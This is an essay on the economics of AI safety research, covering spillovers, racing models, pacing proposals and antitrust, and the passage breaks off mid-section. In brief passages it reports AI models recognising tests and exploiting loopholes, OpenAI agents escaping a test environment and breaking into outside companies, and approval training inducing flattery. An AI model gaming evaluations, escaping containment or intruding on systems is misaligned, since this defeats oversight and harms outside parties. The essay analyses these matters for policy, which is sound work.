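# Why private markets may under-invest in AI safety research, and how far they correct AI failures on their own

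## The claim and the economics it rests on

Safety research is research meant to make AI systems understandable, reliable, secure or controllable. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems and pay for much of this research, so its scale depends heavily on what it is worth to them. They may fund too little of it if research is worth more to everyone else than to the firm that pays for it, and economists have argued since the 1950s that it usually is. But a company whose product fails in front of its customers has a strong motive to find out why, which is some reason for optimism.

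Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, tries to distinguish the two cases. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, published the memo in June 2025. Kraprayoon mainly argues for federal research funding, but near the end addresses the objection that the private sector will fix AI reliability and security on its own.

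Private markets will partly correct AI failures on their own. Companies fix the failures that hurt their profits, such as chatbots that serve customers badly or autonomous vehicles that crash. They fix visible and immediate problems first, because customers demand it or the firm fears liability. In market self-correction, firms fix failures without a new public rule because customers, investors, insurers or rivals make those failures costly.

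Kraprayoon expects the pressure to be too weak in three areas. The first is understanding emergent capabilities, which are abilities that appear in larger or further-trained models and that nobody predicted from smaller ones. This takes costly fundamental research with little immediate commercial return. The second is protecting AI infrastructure against foreign states, which is likely to take years of development, and companies can fail to coordinate on it without "a clear demand signal". Much of what needs protecting is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The third is managing the dangers that arise when many AI agents, systems that act on their own, interact with one another. These might go unmanaged because of "unclear liability attribution", meaning it is hard to decide whose conduct caused the harm and who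 must pay for it.

The argument is short and hedged. Kraprayoon writes that companies are "less likely" to deal with these areas adequately, but does not estimate how far short they will fall. Elsewhere in the memo, Kraprayoon acknowledges that companies need security solutions to win enterprise customers and enter regulated industries, which gives them a commercial reason to pay for at least some of the work. The memo leaves out most of the economics needed to judge whether the argument holds.

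### Returns, externalities and public goods

The private return on an investment is what it earns the firm that pays for it, while the social return is what it earns everyone, including that firm. The two differ when there is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction and so is not reflected in the price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the stock examples of a factory that pollutes its neighbours' air and a beekeeper whose bees pollinate someone else's orchard.

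AI safety involves both positive and negative externalities. If a developer finds and publishes a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model, rivals can use the method without paying, and that part of its value is a spillover. If the developer skips the research and its model harms people who never bought anything from it, the harm falls on outsiders. In both cases the firm has less reason to do the research than society does, but the remedies differ. A court can deal with the harm to outsiders by making the developer pay for the damage, provided the firm has the assets to pay. This does not address the spillover, because even a firm that pays for all the damage it causes earns nothing from the accidents its published method prevents at other companies.

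A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. National defence is the usual example. A published research finding comes close to fitting this definition, but an unpublished one does not, because its owner can keep others from using it. The boundary shifts with technology and law. Radio broadcasts, for example, stopped being a public good when broadcasters could cheaply shut out people who had not paid. Safety research is therefore not automatically a public good, because a developer can keep the results in-house and use them to sell a more reliable product. Everyone else's systems are then less safe than they could be if the results were shared, which would cost almost nothing.

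### Why firms under-fund basic research

The classic argument centres on that dilemma and goes back to two economists associated with the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Richard Nelson published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959, and Arrow gave the fuller theoretical treatment in "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962).

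Arrow treats research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Passing information on costs almost nothing, so its efficient price is close to zero, but at that price nobody has a financial reason to discover it. If the discoverer charges more, some people who could have used the information go without. Charging is also difficult because buyers can't judge what information is worth until they know it, and by then they have it. Using the information tends to reveal it, and employees carry it to other firms. Patents only partly solve this problem. Arrow gives the example of tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might cover the uses of that metal, but another inventor who now thinks of testing related metals has also used the discovery, and no workable law would let the discoverer collect a fee for that.

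Risk also discourages firms from investing, because nobody can predict the output of research from its inputs. Insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Large corporations can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considers this an imperfect solution. He concludes that firms will invest too little in research and that "this underinvestment will be greater for more basic research". The output of basic research is used mainly in other research, where its value is most conjectural and a fee for using it is hardest to collect.

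In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson stands by most of the old paper but drops its assumption that basic research goes on with little interest in practical use. Work on the history of the transistor had shown otherwise. Much fundamental science starts from a puzzle about why some technology works. An AI developer that studies the unexpected abilities of its own models is doing fundamental research and also learning about its product, so the fact that research is fundamental does not by itself show that a firm will not pay for it.

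Economists have estimated the gap for corporate research in general. In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) studied 1,985 American firms with data running to 2015. One firm's research helps firms that work on similar technology, but it hurts firms that sell similar products by taking business from them. If the harm to rivals were large enough, companies could be doing too much research. To separate the two effects, the economists measured how closely firms' patents overlapped and, independently, how closely their sales did. They found that the benefits to other firms were larger than the harm to rivals. They estimated the social return on additional research at 57.7% and the private return at 13.6%, a ratio of about four to one. The earlier study they were updating had found a ratio of three to one.

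These firms come from across the economy, so the figures don't measure the returns to AI safety research specifically. *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment*, a 2026 evidence review by Innovation Growth Lab, reports that social returns to research as a whole significantly exceed private ones, but that there is little consensus on how large the benefits are. The estimates still establish a presumption that social returns exceed private ones, and anyone who thinks safety research is an exception needs to give a reason.

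### Five firms and one project

Firms can fail to fund something that all of them want. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a safety project would cost $100 million and its results would be worth $60 million to each of five frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), or $300 million in all. No firm will fund it alone, since it would lose $40 million. If all five split the cost, each pays $20 million and comes out $40 million ahead. But a firm that stays out while the others go ahead gets the full $60 million without paying.

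| Firms that pay | Cost to each payer ($m) | Net gain to each payer ($m) | Net gain to each non-payer ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 40 | none |
| 4 | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 | −40 | 60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each firm would rather let the others pay, which is called free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that a free rider problem need not be a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, in which refusing to contribute is best whatever anyone else does, although textbooks often present it as one. In this example, a firm's best choice depends on what the others do. If only one other firm is willing to share the cost, joining brings a gain of $10 million and refusing brings nothing. If two others have already committed, refusing is better. Every firm therefore has a reason to wait and see whether two others will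 commit, so the project may start late or not at all.

The small number of firms makes a private solution more plausible. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, because each sees that the work will stop if he fails to do his part, while a thousand people could hardly manage it. Five developers are closer to the two neighbours, and they could sign a contract under which each pays $20 million only if the other four do. If one firm refused, the project would not go ahead and that firm would lose $40 million. Econlib's *Public Goods* describes a similar solution, in which firms that benefit from one another's research pool their resources in a joint project.

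If the project were instead worth $15 million to each firm and $225 million to the public, the total benefit would still be $300 million, well above the $100 million cost. But the firms together would gain only $75 million, so no contract among them would raise the money. A joint venture can solve free riding within an industry, but it doesn't account for the benefit to everyone else. That is the larger problem if the worst AI failures would fall mainly on outsiders.

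In a coordination failure, parties whose interests do not conflict fail to act because they do not know what the others will do, not because they are trying to free-ride. A chipmaker might build more secure hardware if it knew that developers would buy it, and developers might commit to buying it if they knew it would exist. Kraprayoon's remark about a missing demand signal seems to describe such a failure.

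This does not mean that private contributions will be zero. In a typical laboratory game, ten students receive €10 each and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If all of them give everything, each ends with €20, but a student who keeps the €10 while the rest give theirs ends with €28. Contributions are usually 40% to 60% of the total that would be best for the group. They fall when the game is repeated and rise when the players can talk face to face. Companies may behave differently from students, but the pattern suggests that private contributors will more often provide too little of a public good than none.

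Kraprayoon's reasons look incomplete because high cost and slow returns are not market failures. Firms fund expensive, slow projects when they expect to keep enough of the proceeds, and a project that returns little to anybody should go unfunded. The argument about emergent capabilities also depends on the findings being worth much more to others than to the developer that pays for them. The argument about infrastructure security depends on either the coordination failure or a stolen model doing much of its damage to people other than its owner. The multi-agent case is the most straightforward, since a firm that expects nobody to trace a harm back to it has little financial reason to prevent that harm.

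### Little, too little, and who would do better

People often conflate the claims that firms spend little on AI safety research, that they spend less than would be best for society, and that government would do better.

The amount firms spend does not by itself show whether they under-invest. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts private AI investment in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal non-defence spending on AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. It also says that firms can invest heavily in AI and still invest less than is best for society. Conversely, a small budget may be enough if there is little useful work to fund.

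Under-investment means that another dollar of spending would bring society more than a dollar of benefit. The total spent, however large or small, cannot prove this. The claim requires some estimate of what further research would achieve and for whom, which for AI safety means estimating harms that have mostly not happened.

Even if firms do under-invest, government would not necessarily do better. Arrow thought that government or some other body outside the profit system would have to finance research, but he saw two problems with deciding how much to spend and making sure that recipients spend it efficiently. He also cited a warning from Charles Hitch, a RAND colleague, that governments tend to avoid risky lines of invention. Kealey, a biomedical researcher, goes much further and holds that public support for science is wasteful and unnecessary. Nelson attacked this view in *A Science Funding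 Contrarian*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, by pointing out that drug companies rely heavily on publicly funded biology.

Public research has a good record overall. Clancy (2025), in *May 2025 Updates*, compares estimated social returns of 140% to 210% on non-defence public research with about 55% on private research. But De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, calculate that the United States captures only about half of the productivity benefits of its public non-defence research. Because the rest spills over to other countries, a government that considers only its own citizens may also under-invest. These returns are also for public research as a whole. Arrow suspected that governments could do no better than estimate future returns from past ones, and research on emergent capabilities or interacting AI agents has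 little track record so far.

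## The case that markets under-invest

If firms in every industry do less research than would be best for society, AI safety may be just one more example. People who think the shortfall is unusually large in AI safety argue that much of the harm from an AI failure falls on people who have no dealings with the developer, often long after the decision that caused it. They also argue that the leading developers are in a race, so spending on safety may put a developer behind its rivals.

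### Harm that never reaches the developer

Markets correct an AI failure only if someone notices it, traces it to a product and then costs the developer money by cancelling a contract, suing or selling shares. This can happen within days when a company's chatbot gives customers wrong answers. But when a criminal uses a model to write a more convincing scam, the victim may never learn that AI played a part, let alone whose AI it was, so the developer would earn very little by preventing the loss.

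The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, finds that evidence on AI risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess" while AI systems improve quickly. For example, criminals are known to use AI for fraud and blackmail, but there is little systematic data on how often this happens or how much harm it does. Testing before release has also become less reliable because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so the tests can miss dangerous abilities. Governments therefore risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to harm if they wait. Customers and investors have the same trouble judging a developer, usually with less information than governments have.

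Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, but most such risk management remains voluntary. The amount of safety work therefore depends mostly on what companies choose to do, and outsiders find it hard to see who is doing it well. This does not prove that companies do too little, and Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations.

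The spillover from a safety test grows if every developer adopts it, because buyers and regulators can then compare one company's models with another's.

Some developers say they want other companies to benefit from their safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a leading developer, explains that the company's founders hoped its safety methods, "once published, could be adopted by other companies". Amodei also says that some recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. If this is right, part of the social return comes back to the firm as better staff. Amodei doesn't estimate how large that part is, and he has an obvious interest in giving this account.

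### Why more rivals can mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives the most direct model of the race. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means systems that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, based on what it expects the others to choose. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. Being first is worth a great deal, and a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one caused it.

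A toy version of the economists' model shows how this works, though it is much cruder because it leaves out time. Suppose that *n* firms split a fixed pool of resources equally, and that a firm's chance of finishing first is its share of the industry's total spending on speed. The chance that its AGI is catastrophic equals the fraction of its own resources it puts into speed. A safe win is worth $100 billion to the winner and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion. No firm can gain by changing its own split when each puts (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1) of its resources into speed.

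| Firms | Share spent on speed (also the chance of catastrophe) | Expected value to each firm ($bn) | Expected value to a firm that quits while the rest carry on as before ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | −20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −25 |
| 5 | 28.6% | −14.3 | −28.6 |
| 10 | 31.0% | −24.1 | −31.0 |

Speed becomes more tempting as more firms compete. If a firm with one equal rival doubles its spending on speed, its chance of winning rises by a third, from 1/2 to 2/3. With nine equal rivals, the same doubling raises its chance by 82%, from 1/10 to 2/11. The firm's own caution matters only if it wins, which becomes less likely with each firm that joins.

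With five firms, each expects to lose $14.3 billion from the race, and all would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that quits alone expects to lose twice as much, because it gives up its chance of the prize and still suffers if someone else causes a catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI when there are fewer of them than a critical number, and above that number they race even though they expect to lose. Dziuda explains in their university's account of the work (UChicago Harris, 2026) that firms that will suffer from a catastrophe anyway "may as well participate". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead models the race as an investment decision in which the second firm to arrive gets nothing, and also finds conditions under which firms rush to deploy at an expected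 loss.

A common rule can help everyone in this situation. If an enforceable limit held the five toy firms to 10% on speed, each would expect to gain $8 billion. Without enforcement, firms would break the limit, because a firm that moved to 20% while the others stayed at 10% would expect to gain $13.3 billion.

The result assumes that a new firm shares a fixed pool of resources with existing firms and brings no money of its own. If each firm instead gets more resources, AGI arrives sooner on average, and the outcome can be safer when there are few competitors but is more dangerous when there are many. The result also assumes a very large prize for coming first. If second place were worth nearly as much, firms would have much less reason to hurry.

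The assumption in this model that is most open to challenge is that speed and safety compete for the same resources. Much safety research also makes a product more reliable, and customers pay for reliability, so a firm can fund this research and still gain on its rivals. The model therefore applies best to safety research that customers never notice.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

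Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model when two firms release a product over two periods. Each firm can release its technology immediately, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide later. A firm can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe, but pays for only part of the damage. If one firm releases first and its product is safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other enters, because its users supply data that improve the product and find switching inconvenient.

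Their formulas give an example of a race when testing is perfect. Suppose two firms' products each have a 20% chance of being unsafe and are moderately likely to share the same flaw. A safe product with the market to itself earns $100 million a period, an unsafe one costs its maker $450 million, and a firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market. If both firms wait and test, each expects to earn $44 million. If both release at once, each expects $39 million. But a firm that releases alone expects $48.4 million and leaves its rival with $29.6 million. Each firm therefore does better by releasing immediately, whatever the other does, but both then expect to earn less than if they had both waited.

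The outcome depends on the size of the head start. If the early firm keeps only 60% of the market, each firm waits if it expects the other to wait and releases if it expects the other to release. If the early firm keeps 55%, both firms wait regardless of what they expect the other to do.

Competition can also make firms too slow. If two firms' technologies have the same flaws and private tests are poor, the easiest way for a firm to learn whether its product is safe is to watch what happens to its rival's. Each firm then prefers the other to go first, and early release is less common than would be best for the two together. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competition is more dangerous when there are more firms, whereas Choi and colleagues find that even two firms can release too early or too late, depending on the head start and the quality of testing. In both models, competition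 is dangerous when the reward for being first is large. Choi and colleagues add that the right level of liability can align the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm may still be tempted to release before the other.

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms continuously adjust their speed while knowledge about safety advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the only stable outcome is for the leader to pause until safety knowledge catches up, which it does without a government requiring it to. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be stable.

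This limits the claim that competition forces firms to be reckless. However, the firms in this model slow down because they fear for their own profits. They ignore losses to the public, so a danger that is serious for society but small compared with the gains from racing does not restrain them. Restraint is also harder to sustain if a company can build more capable systems in secret, since it can gain a longer lead before its rival responds. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), shows that if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may carry on until disaster strikes.

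In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster progress on safety makes restraint between rivals more likely and easier to sustain, which is an extra benefit of safety research. But nobody in the model pays for that research, and the rate at which safety advances is taken as given. The model can therefore explain why firms might develop AI faster than safety research can keep up, but not how much of that research they would fund.

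### What society should be willing to spend

The racing models show why private spending might be too low, but they don't show what the right amount would be. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to estimate it. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starts from the figure that US agencies use when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, which is about $10 million for each life saved. If AI carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, then removing that risk is worth

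$10,000,000 × 1% = $100,000 per person.

US GDP is about $85,000 per person a year, so the benefit is worth more than a year of GDP. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 per person a year, or about 6% of GDP. Spread over 10 years, it comes to about 12%.

This is the value of removing the risk completely, which no budget could guarantee. Jones therefore models people dividing their income between consumption and reducing the risk. The best ratio of risk-reducing spending to consumption is approximately the product of three numbers: how strongly the risk responds to spending, the risk itself, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones suggests that 1% more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01%, a responsiveness of 0.01. With that responsiveness, a 1% risk, and a remaining life worth about 180 years of consumption, the ratio is about 1.8%.

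In the full model, Jones's central case gives a much higher figure, 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. It assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that part. Halving the original risk to 0.5% lowers the figure to 8.3%. Nobody knows the true values, so Jones also ran ten million simulations that drew the values at random from wide ranges.

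| Assumptions | Average best share of GDP | Simulations in which the best amount is zero | Simulations in which it is at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0–2%, counting only people alive now | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Same risk, with modest weight on future generations | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of 0–10%, counting only people alive now | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

In most of these simulations, society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year. But in a third of the first set it should spend nothing, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. Few simulations fall in between, so modest changes in the assumptions can move the best budget from very large to zero. In the central case, the first dollar spent brings roughly three dollars of benefit. If spending were one-fifth as effective, that dollar would bring about 60 cents. Spending nothing would also be best if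 the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

The 65.1% is the share of Jones's simulations in which society should spend at least 1% of GDP, with every value in the chosen ranges given an equal chance. It is not the probability that society should spend that much. The result depends heavily on the range for the effectiveness of spending, which is not based on measurements of what safety research has achieved.

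The main objection is that a person may be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a risk even if there is nothing useful to buy. One per cent of GDP is about $850 per person, or close to $290 billion a year for the United States. That is more than twice the $109 billion that CSIS cites for American private investment in AI of every kind in 2024. There may not be enough trained researchers or good ideas to use such a sum. Much of it could go on higher salaries for the same people, or on capability research labelled as safety. Jones's model assumes that each extra dollar achieves a little less than the one before, but it doesn't include a shortage of researchers or a limit on how quickly a new field can grow.

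The objection is a good one against spending $290 billion next year. It is weaker against the claim that firms under-invest, which requires only that a somewhat larger budget would do more good than it cost. If today's spending is a tiny fraction of 1% of GDP, the field could make good use of a doubling even if it couldn't absorb a hundredfold increase. The money could also pay for things other than research. Jones takes the comparison from Covid-19, when Americans in effect spent about 4% of GDP on safety by giving up economic activity. Developing AI more slowly would cost output in much the same way, and it would need no new researchers.

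Jones estimates how much society should spend but doesn't measure how far companies fall short of that amount. They would fall short because no developer could collect $100,000 from every person its research protected, most of whom are not its customers. Jones considers the result almost certainly inefficient without intervention, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

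### Developers ask for help with slowing down

In 2026, AI developers began to say that they could not slow down alone. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos that he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused as well. Amodei agreed, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

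A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, signed it within a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories describe "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. They do not ask for an immediate slowdown or any binding rule.

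Amodei (2026) went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up, and it proposes three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to on its own. The second is to set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which needs the other companies in democratic countries to take part. The third needs agreement between governments, including authoritarian ones. The November essay then proposed binding rules, outlining legislation that would require risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI. Amodei still opposes a complete pause.

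These statements fit the racing models fairly well. Anthropic was willing to open itself to inspection even if no other firm did, but Amodei treated limits on speed as a matter for the whole industry. The statements also suggest that Axios's headline may describe the wrong game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm would keep racing even if it knew that its rivals had stopped, but Hassabis and Amodei said they would prefer to stop in that case. If they meant it, they lack confidence in one another, and outside inspectors could do a lot to provide it.

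What companies say is weak evidence, though, and none has shown what it would lose by slowing down alone. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Yet Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If both are right, caution has hurt the company less than the most pessimistic models would suggest.

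Karpf agrees that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Other critics suspect regulatory capture, where rules meant to protect the public end up serving the companies they govern. A leading firm gains if everyone must slow down while it is ahead, and expensive testing requirements burden small newcomers most. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

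Bueno de Mesquita notes that firms may support common rules for a selfish reason that also helps the public: the rules relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Firms may also support rules to keep newcomers out, and the same model makes the two motives hard to separate. It implies that a race with fewer firms is safer, so a rule that excluded newcomers could both reduce the danger and enrich the incumbents. A better test than self-interest is whether a proposal would bind the leading firm as tightly as its rivals, and whether someone independent would check compliance.

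### Agreements among rivals

Antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to solve the problem by themselves. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to produce less. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that bidding would lead to unsafe work.

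Amodei's essay appeared on September 12, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed with it the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that six days later, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs claim that the companies illegally agreed to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce", so that subscribers get less for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs cite the employees' statement from July as an early sign of coordination. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an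 exemption.

Several executives praising an essay may not amount to an agreement. But Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, reports that American specialists in competition law also fear that a collective slowdown would be illegal. The lawsuit shows how poorly the law fits the problem. The plaintiffs count what subscribers lose from slower progress, but the main benefit of a slowdown would go to everyone who might suffer from a catastrophe, whether or not they pay for a chatbot. The market already leaves out this benefit.

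Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Joint research is legally safer than a joint slowdown. Since 1984, American courts have had to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against any harm to competition before condemning it. Five developers could probably share the cost of a safety project now, but agreeing to delay their next models would be much riskier legally unless a statute required the delay.

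## The case that markets correct themselves

The racing models assume that a firm must give up some speed to be safe. But if customers want safety and can tell which firms offer it, a careful firm can win business from a careless one, and competition makes products safer. Serious defenders of this view argue that customers, reputation and rivalry correct most ordinary failures, and that governments should strengthen those pressures before trying to replace them. Hardly anyone who writes about AI expects market pressure to deal with every danger.

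### What different customers want

How much safety a developer provides depends partly on its customers. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) examine this in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They draw on dozens of interviews with AI companies, investors, business users and officials.

Businesses are the customers most likely to push developers toward safer AI. A company that relies on a faulty AI system damages its reputation and may face lawsuits, so it wants to know how the system behaves before trusting it with decisions. Operators of power grids and other critical services have even more to lose. AI insiders generally expect businesses to become the industry's largest source of revenue. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from them, and OpenAI expects them to supply about 40% of its revenue by 2030. To win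 these customers, developers might compete to prove that their models are reliable, which Gertz and Kilcrease call a possible "race to the top".

Consumers demand less safety from developers. Consumer products earn money through advertising and small subscriptions, so developers try to attract many users and keep them engaged. A user may worry about an app leaking personal data but care much less about whether it makes cyberattacks easier in general.

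Governments are probably the most cautious customers, especially for military uses, and they are the most likely to consider harm to people outside the transaction. But they can press a developer to remove safeguards. Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over this in 2026.

Developers also use their own models, for example to write the code for the next ones. A company may skimp on safeguards for a system it expects nobody else to use, because it has no outside customer to satisfy. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in 2026 had escaped from a test environment, so customers had no chance to reject them first.

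Gertz and Kilcrease did not measure what any of these groups will pay for safety, but their argument suggests that the same developer may be careful with one product and careless with another. It also suggests that a shift in revenue from consumers to businesses would make the market somewhat safer without any new law.

### Reputation as a deposit

A customer who can't inspect a product may still trust the seller, because the seller wants repeat business. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that future profits work like a deposit, which a firm forfeits if buyers catch it cheating on quality.

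Suppose a firm earns a profit of $100 million a year from repeat customers. At an interest rate of 10%, that income is worth $1 billion today. Skipping a $20 million safety check then pays only if the chance of losing those customers as a result is below 2%, so a firm that cares only about profit could still run the check.

This requires customers to find out about the failure and care about it. It also requires large future profits, which competition makes harder for AI developers to earn. According to Gertz and Kilcrease, a rival usually releases a better model than the leading one within a few months, and a free model about as good as the leading one appears in the same period. Customers can therefore leave easily, but the developer has less profit to lose when they do. Investors may matter more than customers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026,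 with profits projected for 2030 and 2028 respectively, so their value depended heavily on investors' confidence in profits that were still years away.

### Safety methods that improve the product

Some safety research pays for itself because it makes a model more useful. The main historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training rewards the first model for answers that the second model scores highly.

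Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, partly to make AI systems follow human intentions that are hard to write down as rules. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later that year, used the same approach. Other developers adopted it without being required to by regulators, because it made their products better.

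The example also shows the limits of the commercial incentive. Training on approval makes a model produce answers that people approve of, which can include flattery and confident mistakes. It does not explain why the model behaves as it does, which Gertz and Kilcrease note is still a significant challenge. Users reward improvements they can see, so a developer can earn a good return on human feedback but little on research into what the model does when nobody is checking.

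### Companies that sell safety

A firm can also make safety its product. Goodfire, for example, sells tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Other companies sell tests, monitoring or protection against attacks. The precedent is computer security, where CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks grew large by selling protection against break-ins.

Such companies can solve the free-rider problem. In the earlier hypothetical, a project costs $100 million and is worth $60 million to each of five developers. A start-up could do the work, build the results into software and charge each developer $30 million. It would make a $50 million profit, and each developer would come out $30 million ahead. A developer that refused to pay would not get the software. The start-up also avoids part of Arrow's difficulty with selling information, because customers can use the software without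 learning how it works.

Founders in this field also say that sales are a good test of whether research is useful, because a company runs out of money if nobody adopts its work, while a grant-funded team can continue for years.

But customers pay only for benefits to themselves, so the start-up could not cover its costs if most of the project's value went to the public. Sales would then be a misleading measure of the project's value, since a product can fail commercially and still be worth far more than it costs.

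### Tsoy's model of a supply chain

Most people use AI models through another company's product, and that company is often the first to suffer when the model fails. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how this affects spending on safety. Tsoy, a researcher at the INSAIT institute in Sofia, considers one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, or deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

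The game has four stages. First, the provider decides how much safety training to do. Each deployer then bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model. Next, each deployer decides how much safety training to add. Finally, the deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to produce. In the main version, only the deployers lose reputation or pay fines when accidents happen.

A deployer's cost for each unit it produces is

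*a* + *b* / *N*^β, where *N* = *k* + *n*^ρ.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* sets the size of the accident costs that training can remove. *N* is the effective amount of safety data, and β determines how quickly accidents become rarer as *N* grows. If β is ½, four times as much data halves the avoidable accident cost, and sixteen times as much halves it again. This pattern, a power law, resembles how a language model's errors fall with more training data.

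The deployer has *k* examples of its own, and the provider has *n*. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits a deployer's task less well than the deployer's own data does. If ρ is ½, 10,000 of the provider's examples are only as useful to a deployer as 100 of its own, but every deployer benefits from them.

Each deployer adds data until one more example costs as much as it saves. This gives a target of

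*N* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of an example and *A* is how much profit the deployer loses when its unit cost rises. If the provider supplies part of the target, the deployer supplies only the rest.

Competition works through *A*. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. That is a gain to the deployer but not to the industry, so the deployers end up buying more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. For five deployers and a β of ½, Tsoy's formulas give these results when the deployers still do some of their own training:

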